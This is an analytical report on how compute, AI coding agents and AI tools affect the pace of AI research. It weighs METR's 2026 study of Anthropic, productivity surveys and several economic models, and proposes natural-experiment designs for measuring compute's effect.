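Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if each line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025, standard economic models all imply that coding agents have at least doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree, and only Claude had checked the mathematics.

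People probably write more code per project now that code takes less effort to produce, so eight times as much code would mean fewer than eight times as many projects. In the simple production function from the beginning of this report, research output rises by a factor of 8^f, where f is the elasticity of output with respect to code. That factor is 2 if f is a third and 2.8 if f is a half. Output may rise by less, because code may matter less than these values of f imply and the additional code may be less useful than the old.

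Evidence from other software suggests a smaller gain. MIT Sloan reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads had not risen to match. Getting 1.3 times the releases from 2.8 times the activity corresponds to an f of about a quarter. At that value, eight times the code would bring about 1.7 times the output. This is only a rough check, because Anthropic's engineers are not typical programmers and a release is not a research result, but it shows that the gain could be below Kwa's lower limit of 2.

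Researchers' own estimates are higher. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent reported about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's own survey of technical workers had the same basic weakness. Its median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question.

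In November 2026 METR published a study of Anthropic that relied less on what people believed. METR's researchers spent about 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports the main result: the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR put the pace of improvement on well-specified tasks in October 2026 at about twice the earlier rate, and said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise it.

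METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the use of AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it, though with a great deal of uncertainty. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one, and AI multiplied that by about 1.7.

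This is the best evidence so far that frontier research has become more dependent on tools, but it doesn't show that compute has become unimportant. METR's conclusion is about why progress sped up. Training compute kept growing and presumably still produced a large part of the progress, as it had before.

The true acceleration could be smaller, because the benchmarks consist of tasks that are easy to check, on which models may improve faster than at other work, and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also cannot repeat the analysis. METR wrote that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", in a passage quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI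 Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it hard to tell by how much.

METR is more independent than Anthropic's own staff. It takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration, so the company was not simply publicizing a high estimate.

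By October, Anthropic's employees were estimating in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. In any case, a laboratory's progress would rise by less than its staff's speed because experiments still need chips, though opinions differ on how much less. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses three estimates of how much faster everybody would have to work for progress to double. The last two columns are calculated from these estimates, assuming that the elasticity of progress with respect to staff speed stays constant.

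| Source of the estimate | Speed-up of labour needed to double progress | Elasticity of progress with respect to labour speed | Progress if labour is 12 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | about 5 times | 0.43 | 2.9 times |
| AI Futures Project's model, as Redwood understands it | about 8 times | 0.33 | 2.3 times |
| Anthropic, as Redwood interprets it | about 40 times | 0.19 | 1.6 times |

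METR's estimates imply that AI has multiplied the pace by about 1.7. Under the first two elasticities, employees would have to work 3 to 5 times as fast to produce that increase. The increase is consistent with employees working 12 times as fast only under the third. Because the programmers in METR's first trial judged their own speed so badly, exaggeration seems a more likely explanation than the third elasticity, though both could be partly true.

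Cunningham and colleagues used reported productivity gains to examine whether AI research could keep accelerating without more people or training compute. They calculate that, for this to happen, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate that the actual gain since coding agents arrived has been about 9 per cent per point, and is rising. Over ten points, productivity would grow 2.4-fold at 9 per cent per point and fourfold at 15 per cent. The 9 per cent estimate is based on reports of how much faster engineers have become, so it could be too high for the same reasons as the polls.

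### The compute that agents use

AI agents need chips whenever they work, so a chip shortage can immediately slow research done with them by raising prices or limiting use. This affects even theorists who run no experiments.

Spending on research agents may already be large. In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint. If each cost $1 an hour to run, the total would be about $260 million a year. At the alignment project's $22.50 an hour, which probably included the cost of training models, it would be $5.9 billion. Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for research, training and internal use in the first half of 2026. If it kept spending at that rate all year, agents could account for between about 2 per cent and half of the total.

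Cunningham and colleagues warn that inference compute could become a bottleneck if it and model capabilities are strong complements. But better models can also reduce the need for chips, for instance by solving in one attempt what used to take 20. A laboratory may still not save any compute, because harder problems become worth attempting when each attempt is more likely to succeed, and researchers may then run more agents than before.

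METR saw no sign that training or experiment compute would seriously hold Anthropic back over the following 12 months. It had little confidence in this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as new data came in, including records of what Anthropic spent on running agents. If these spending figures were published regularly alongside the GPU-hours used for experiments, they would show whether the company's researchers are getting more out of each chip or just using more chips to run their tools.

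## What faster hardware does to research productivity

Extra compute can speed up a field directly by letting its researchers run more experiments or run their AI agents for longer. It can also help indirectly, when developers elsewhere use extra compute to build better tools and the field's researchers adopt them. The direct effect begins as soon as the chips are running, while the indirect effect takes longer because developers must first train, test and release a better tool.

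Elasticities multiply along each path, as the first section explained, and Cunningham and colleagues add these products across all paths to get the total elasticity. They state this rule for algorithms, which help researchers find further algorithms both directly and by making AI systems more capable. The same arithmetic applies to any input in such a network, including chips.

### Two fields with the same total elasticity

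This example uses two hypothetical fields with invented elasticities. Researchers in Field A train their own models, while those in Field B mostly use tools that others have built.

| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct elasticity with respect to compute | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Elasticity of research with respect to tools | 0 | 0.4 |
| Elasticity of tools with respect to compute | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Indirect elasticity (the two previous rows multiplied) | 0 | 0.20 |
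| Total elasticity | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Field A's direct elasticity is close to the estimate for object detection, and Field B's is close to the estimate for a group that fine-tunes small language models.

If everyone's compute doubles, Field A speeds up by about 19 per cent at once (2^0.25 = 1.19). Field B speeds up by about 3.5 per cent at first, rising to 19 per cent when the better tools arrive.

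If everyone's compute halves, Field A immediately slows by about 16 per cent and Field B by about 3 per cent. Field B eventually falls 16 per cent behind as well, but only compared with the progress it would have made with the tools that developers now lack the compute to build.

These figures assume constant elasticities, which matters more for cuts in compute than for increases. If compute and researchers were strict complements (σ = 0), and each field had exactly as much compute as its researchers needed, halving the compute would halve the output of both fields. That loss is three times what a constant elasticity predicts for Field A and about 15 times the immediate loss it predicts for Field B. Doubling the compute would add nothing, because there would be no researchers to use the extra compute.

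A field with spare capacity would avoid the loss. If its GPUs are idle nine-tenths of the time, it can give up half of them without slowing down. The size of the loss therefore depends on how much of its compute a field already uses, as well as on σ.

Less extreme values of σ also lead to very different losses when the cut in compute is deep. With a starting elasticity of 0.25 and σ = 0.5, Field A loses 20 per cent of its output when compute is halved, compared with 16 per cent at σ = 1. When compute falls by nine-tenths, it loses 69 per cent, compared with 44 per cent. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ for frontier laboratories, about 0 and 2.58, are too far apart to show which case applies to them.

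### When one average for all of AI goes wrong

A forecaster who knew only the total elasticities would treat Fields A and B as identical, which works while compute grows steadily. Suppose compute doubles every year and new tools take two years to reach Field B. Field B's pace still rises by 19 per cent a year, the same as Field A's, because each year it gains from that year's chips and from tools that developers built with the chips of two years earlier.

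If compute then stops growing, Field A's pace stops rising immediately. Field B's pace rises by another 15 per cent in each of the next two years, because tools developed with earlier chips are still arriving. During those two years, someone watching only Field B might conclude that research no longer depends on chips. We can't detect the delay between chips and tools from records of a long period of steady growth, because it has no visible effect until growth changes.

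An average can also mislead when hardware reaches only some users. In a shortage, large developers may outbid universities for chips. Suppose the developers' compute doubles while the compute of research groups in both fields halves. Research in Field A slows by 16 per cent. Field B loses 3 per cent from its own reduced compute but gains 15 per cent from better tools, so it ends up about 11 per cent faster. If the developers own most of the chips, total compute nearly doubles, and applying an elasticity of 0.25 to that total would give a gain of nearly 19 per cent for both fields.

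Even a correct average of the elasticities underestimates the average effect of a very large increase in compute. The two direct elasticities average 0.15, which implies a 2.8-fold increase in pace with 1,000 times the compute. But Field A's pace would rise 5.6-fold and Field B's 1.4-fold, an average of 3.5. The larger the increase in compute, the more the average depends on the field that responds most.

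### Better chips replace old ones gradually

A hardware improvement helps only with the chips a laboratory buys from then on, so doubling what a dollar of new hardware can do does not by itself double the laboratory's compute. Because a software improvement raises the useful output of every chip the laboratory already owns, *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation affects the economy, treats the two kinds of improvement differently.

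*GATE* cites evidence that computing hardware loses about 30 per cent of its capacity a year through failure and obsolescence. The table assumes that a laboratory spends just enough to replace what it loses, and that chip makers suddenly double the computation a dollar buys. The last column uses Field A's elasticity.

| Time since the improvement | Laboratory's compute | Gain in pace, Field A |
|---|---|---|
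| 1 year | 1.26 times | 6% |
| 2 years | 1.45 times | 10% |
| 5 years | 1.78 times | 15% |
| Long run | 2 times | 19% |

A laboratory that is expanding quickly would benefit from faster hardware sooner, since most of its chips would be new. But the industry as a whole can't expand at will. *GATE* notes that a new chip factory takes about 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production, and it assumes that costs rise more than quadratically with the rate of expansion. If every laboratory tries to double its compute in the same year, much of the extra money will go to higher prices.

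The delay also makes a shortage less harmful. If deliveries stopped completely, the laboratory would lose about 26 per cent of its compute in the first year, which would slow Field A by about 7 per cent, and its compute would take more than two years to halve. An interruption of a few months would therefore do little damage to a laboratory that already has its chips, though it could badly hurt one that was counting on a large delivery.

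### One elasticity for fifty years of AI

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, used one elasticity for the whole field over five decades. Their model is the simple production function:

Y = A · K^0.20 · L^0.80

K is the computing power of the computers in use, calculated from US investment in computers, the price of computing speed and the rate at which machines wear out. L is the number of people working as computer systems analysts and computer scientists, and A covers everything else.

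Compute doubled about every two years, while the number of AI papers and patents doubled about every ten. An elasticity of output to compute of 0.20 would explain the difference. Each doubling of compute would multiply output by 2^0.20, so output would double after five doublings of compute, or about ten years.

Douglas and Verstyuk took the 0.20 from national accounts for 2017 rather than fitting it to these records. In those accounts, employees of American research organisations received about 80 per cent of the value those organisations added. If these shares can be used as elasticities, as with a laboratory's budget, the elasticity is 0.80 for labour and 0.20 for capital. It is impressive that an estimate made this way comes anywhere near the records from five decades of AI research.

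However, the explanation of the ratio assumes that the number of researchers stayed constant. If that number had doubled every 20 years, for example, the formula would predict that output grew 2.6-fold per decade instead of doubling. The fitted curves do include researchers, so the five-to-one ratio is a simplification of the full model.

The elasticity depends on several assumptions. The 20 per cent that doesn't go to employees also pays for buildings, other equipment and profits, and Douglas and Verstyuk say it could be an upper bound for compute. The accounts cover all kinds of research organisations, most of which presumably do no AI research. They come from a single year, but the model applies them to the whole period.

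For frontier AI, an elasticity of 0.20 is probably far too low. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing frontier models. By the same reasoning, the elasticity for compute and other capital would be about 0.67, and doubling these inputs would speed up such work by 59 per cent instead of 15.

### Where the fit fails

The model explains 93 per cent of the variance in the long-run records for patents, 88 per cent for papers, and between 66 and 79 per cent for chess ratings and machine learning benchmarks. These percentages are less convincing than they look, because almost any two quantities that grow steadily for decades will be strongly correlated.

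The model mostly underpredicted papers and patents in the early decades and usually overpredicted them in the last decade. Benchmark results grew much faster than the model predicts, doubling about every 2.5 to 3 years, and patents have grown about as fast since 2012.

Douglas and Verstyuk's model assumes that AI uses a constant share of US computers, but they suggest that the share has risen. They point to NVIDIA's revenue, which rose from the equivalent of 3 per cent of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 per cent in 2022. This change seems too small to account for a benchmark index that doubles every three years, and so rises 16-fold over 12 years. At an elasticity of 0.20, doubling compute every two years raises output 2.3-fold over the same period, and a sixfold rise in AI's share brings the total to 3.3-fold.

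The other piece of evidence fits the model better. The compute used to train record-setting models doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2022. If all AI compute had grown that fast, an elasticity of 0.20 would give a doubling time of 2.5 years for output, which matches the benchmarks. But that growth rate comes from a few very large projects. Benchmark records may depend on the compute of the largest users, while the number of papers may depend on that of ordinary research groups, whose compute has grown more slowly. The model uses a single figure for compute, so it can't represent both groups.

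The benchmark doubling times also depend on the choice of scale. For chess, Douglas and Verstyuk divide Elo ratings by 400 and treat the result as a logarithm of progress. If they had divided by 800, the doubling time would have been twice as long. Papers and patents can at least be counted, but a count is a poor measure of their importance.

They see further support in scaling laws, which describe how one kind of model improves with training compute and usually have exponents between 0.05 and 0.15. These exponents are near 0.20, but a scaling law describes one model's score and doesn't measure how quickly researchers find new methods. The similarity could be a coincidence.

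Finally, the model doesn't include the possibility that faster hardware makes researchers more productive by improving their AI tools. Payroll records show what research organisations pay for, so at best they measure the direct effect of compute. The model counts any gain from better AI systems as part of A. Douglas and Verstyuk acknowledge that how AI progress affects the productivity of AI research is still an open question.

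### When better tools help to build the next tools

A frontier laboratory uses its own models to develop their successors, so its indirect path leads back to where it started. As the previous section mentioned, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this loop could keep AI research accelerating by itself if each point of capability made research at least 15 per cent more productive, and they put the actual gain at about 9 per cent. The threshold comes from a condition on the product of three numbers, which has to be greater than 1:

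- the return to research, meaning how fast algorithms improve relative to growth in research effort
- the proportional rise in research effort from one more unit of AI capability
- the units of capability that better algorithms add

The unit is one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so the second number measures how much more productive Anthropic's research became when it switched from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8.

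Cunningham and colleagues put the first number at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They put the third at 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For progress to keep up its pace as ideas get harder to find, the second number must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent per point. At that threshold, doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles research effort.

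The observed value is based on the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, that gain is about 9 per cent per point, so doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about 48 per cent.

The threshold is also uncertain, though, because it depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate in which efficiency, including improvements after the first stage of training, grows tenfold a year. If research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7 per cent, below the observed 9. They also cite growth of 2.5 times a year for pretraining at frontier scale, which would put the threshold at about 18 per cent. Comparing 9 with 15 per cent therefore can't show that the loop is too weak.

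A check based on budgets suggests that the true gain is below 9 per cent. If laboratories spend their money efficiently, the second number equals γ · S, where S is the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers and γ measures what a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of the same one. Cunningham and colleagues derive a γ of 0.15 to 0.3 from older data, so one more point of capability is worth as much as 16 to 35 per cent more copies.

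To reach the 15 per cent threshold, a laboratory would then have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI researchers. Even the observed 9 per cent would require 30 to 60 per cent of the budget. Cunningham and colleagues think laboratories still spend little on running AI researchers compared with what they spend on people and experiments. Either the reported gains are too high or the old value of γ no longer applies to AI agents.

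The same numbers give a rough estimate of hardware's indirect effect at a frontier laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues assume that more training compute and better algorithms raise capabilities equally, so doubling training compute would also add about 4.5 points. At 9 per cent per point, research effort would be about 48 per cent higher once the new model was in use. If the engineers' real gain was twofold instead of fourfold, the increase would be about 22 per cent. Models with more training compute also tend to be newer and to use better algorithms. If the estimate of 6.5 doesn't fully separate these causes, it overstates the effect of hardware.

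Hardware can also help fund more hardware, because a better model brings in revenue or investment that the laboratory can spend on chips to train the next one. In Cunningham and colleagues' extended model, this loop could sustain an acceleration by itself if training compute grows in proportion to the budget and each extra point raises the budget by about 15 per cent. They have no estimate of how much the budget actually rises per point. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but they get most of their money from investors, who respond to expectations as well as results. If investors suddenly lost confidence, compute could grow more slowly even if chips were plentiful.

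### Different kinds of compute lead to different answers

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) also asks when AI progress could keep accelerating on a fixed supply of chips. In this model, compute means only the inference compute used to run AI systems as researchers. These systems can improve in *capability*, the share of research tasks they can do, or in *efficiency*, how much research they produce per unit of compute on those tasks.

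A lasting acceleration requires AI systems to rapidly become more efficient and rapidly take on new tasks. If they become more efficient but can't do any new tasks, the tasks that only people can do delay the rest. If they take on new tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work.

Tadepalli's formula for research output is:

R = [α^(1/σ) · X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

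Here α is the share of tasks that AI can do, L is the number of human researchers, and X is the amount of AI labour, measured in equivalent human researchers. The elasticity of substitution σ, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61, now applies between research tasks. The formula holds when there is enough AI labour for people to do only the tasks that AI can't. When there is less, people also do some of the automated tasks, and output is L + X.

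The formula shows how hardware affects research. Suppose a laboratory's chips provide ten times as much labour as its human researchers.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Half the chips | Twice the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14% less research | 11% more research |
| 90% | 45% less research | 83% more research |

In this example, better tools make research more dependent on compute. When people still do half the tasks, there is soon no useful work left for extra AI labour, but when they do only a tenth, AI running on chips does almost all the research.

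In Tadepalli's model, whether an acceleration lasts does not depend on the number of chips. Having fewer chips slows progress at every stage, but the acceleration can still last if efficiency and capability improve quickly enough. The model gives this result because it leaves out experiments. If AI researchers also needed a fixed amount of experiment compute, extra AI labour would soon achieve little, however efficient it was. Tadepalli names experiment compute as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks and describes the model as a theory of AI labour only.

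Tadepalli estimates the *returns* for capability and efficiency separately, and both have to be above 1. The estimate is 3.45 for capability (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both were above 1 in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of such an acceleration, because the input ranges reflect only the spread of published estimates.

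The result for efficiency depends on leaving out experiment compute. Tadepalli divides the growth of efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, by the growth of research input, measured by staff numbers at AI laboratories. Staff numbers grew about 2.4-fold a year, but researchers were also getting more chips for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If half of research input was compute growing at that rate, total input grew about 2.8-fold a year, and the estimated returns for efficiency fall from just above the threshold to about 0.9, just below it.

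*GATE* combines hardware and software into one stock of effective compute, which a hypothetical planner divides between training and inference. These two uses can partly replace each other. In one example, giving a model 100 times as much inference compute has the same effect on its abilities as giving it ten times as much training compute. *GATE* limits this substitution, so no amount of inference compute can make a small model very capable.

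*GATE* treats algorithmic progress as a function of total research spending in dollars and doesn't represent experiments separately. In this model, a chip shortage can slow algorithmic progress by making the economy poorer or changing which investments are worthwhile, but it can't leave a well-funded team waiting for GPUs.

| Model | What compute means | Does its quantity change? | Main omission |
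|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas and Verstyuk | Computers across the US economy | Yes, following historical records | Effect of AI tools on research |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Training, experiment and inference compute | No in the main model, yes in an extension | Data on inference spending |
| *GATE* | Effective compute for training and inference | Yes, through investment | Separate experiment compute |
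| Tadepalli | Inference compute for AI researchers | No | Training and experiment compute |

Only the model by Cunningham and colleagues represents each of the three uses of compute separately, but it lacks the data to quantify them. It is still the best starting point of the four for questions about chip shortages, because a laboratory short of chips has to decide which of the three uses to cut.

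### Using outside changes in compute to find cause and effect

All these models need elasticities. Most of the available estimates have the same problem as the computer vision ones, because laboratories chose their own compute and the better groups may have had more of it. Douglas and Verstyuk avoid this problem by using payroll shares, but they must assume that organisations spend money efficiently.

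Changes in compute that are unrelated to the quality of the research would give stronger evidence. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a study of the Diamond Light Source that used such a change in research equipment. Grants, delayed deliveries and export controls could create similar changes in compute.

Compute grants would provide the clearest evidence if a programme with too many qualified applicants chose among them by lottery. The winners and losers would differ only by chance, so any lasting difference in their progress would be due to the compute. Where committees score applications instead, researchers could compare groups just above and just below the cutoff.

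The grants would have to be large for a study to detect their effect. Doubling a group's compute should raise its progress by about 10 per cent, based on the pooled elasticity of 0.145 for computer vision. Output varies much more than this between groups. If one group often produces two or three times as much as another (a standard deviation of 1 in the natural logarithm of output), a study would need about 800 winners and 800 losers for the expected difference to be twice the standard error. If the winners got ten times their usual compute, about 70 of each would be enough. Giving many groups a little extra compute may be fairer, but we will learn less about how compute affects progress.

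Delayed deliveries could work similarly. Suppose two universities order the same cluster in the same month, but a factory problem delays one delivery by six months. The difference in their output during those six months would measure the direct effect. The delay has to be accidental, because suppliers may serve their most important customers first, and those customers may also have the best researchers.

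Export controls change access for many more people at once. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. One could compare Chinese research with research elsewhere, before and after the change, and check whether fields that use a lot of compute fell behind more than fields that use little. Comparing fields helps separate the effect of the controls from other changes in those years, such as changes in funding and in cooperation between the two countries, which would have affected both kinds of field.

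The main difficulty would be finding out how much compute researchers actually lost. Companies can stockpile chips before a chip restriction takes effect, rent them in another country or buy weaker ones that are still allowed. If a laboratory was recorded as losing half its compute but lost only a tenth, its steady output would make compute look unimportant. Researchers may also develop methods that need less compute if the restriction lasts, so results from the first year may not hold in the fifth.

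All three designs leave out the effect that compute has through tools, because they compare groups that have different amounts of compute but use the same tools. If Field B's researchers in one country lose half their compute, they can still download the models that everyone else uses. The comparison would correctly show a direct loss of about 3 per cent, but it would miss the larger loss if the developers of those models lost their chips too.

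To measure the indirect effect of compute through AI tools, researchers would need an outside change in access to those tools. For example, a company might stop offering its model in one country while research groups there keep their own GPUs. Comparing those groups with groups that still have the model would give the elasticity of research with respect to tools. Multiplying that elasticity by the effect of training compute on tool quality would give the indirect effect. Scaling experiments can estimate how training compute affects tool quality, because developers can train the same kind of model with different amounts of compute.
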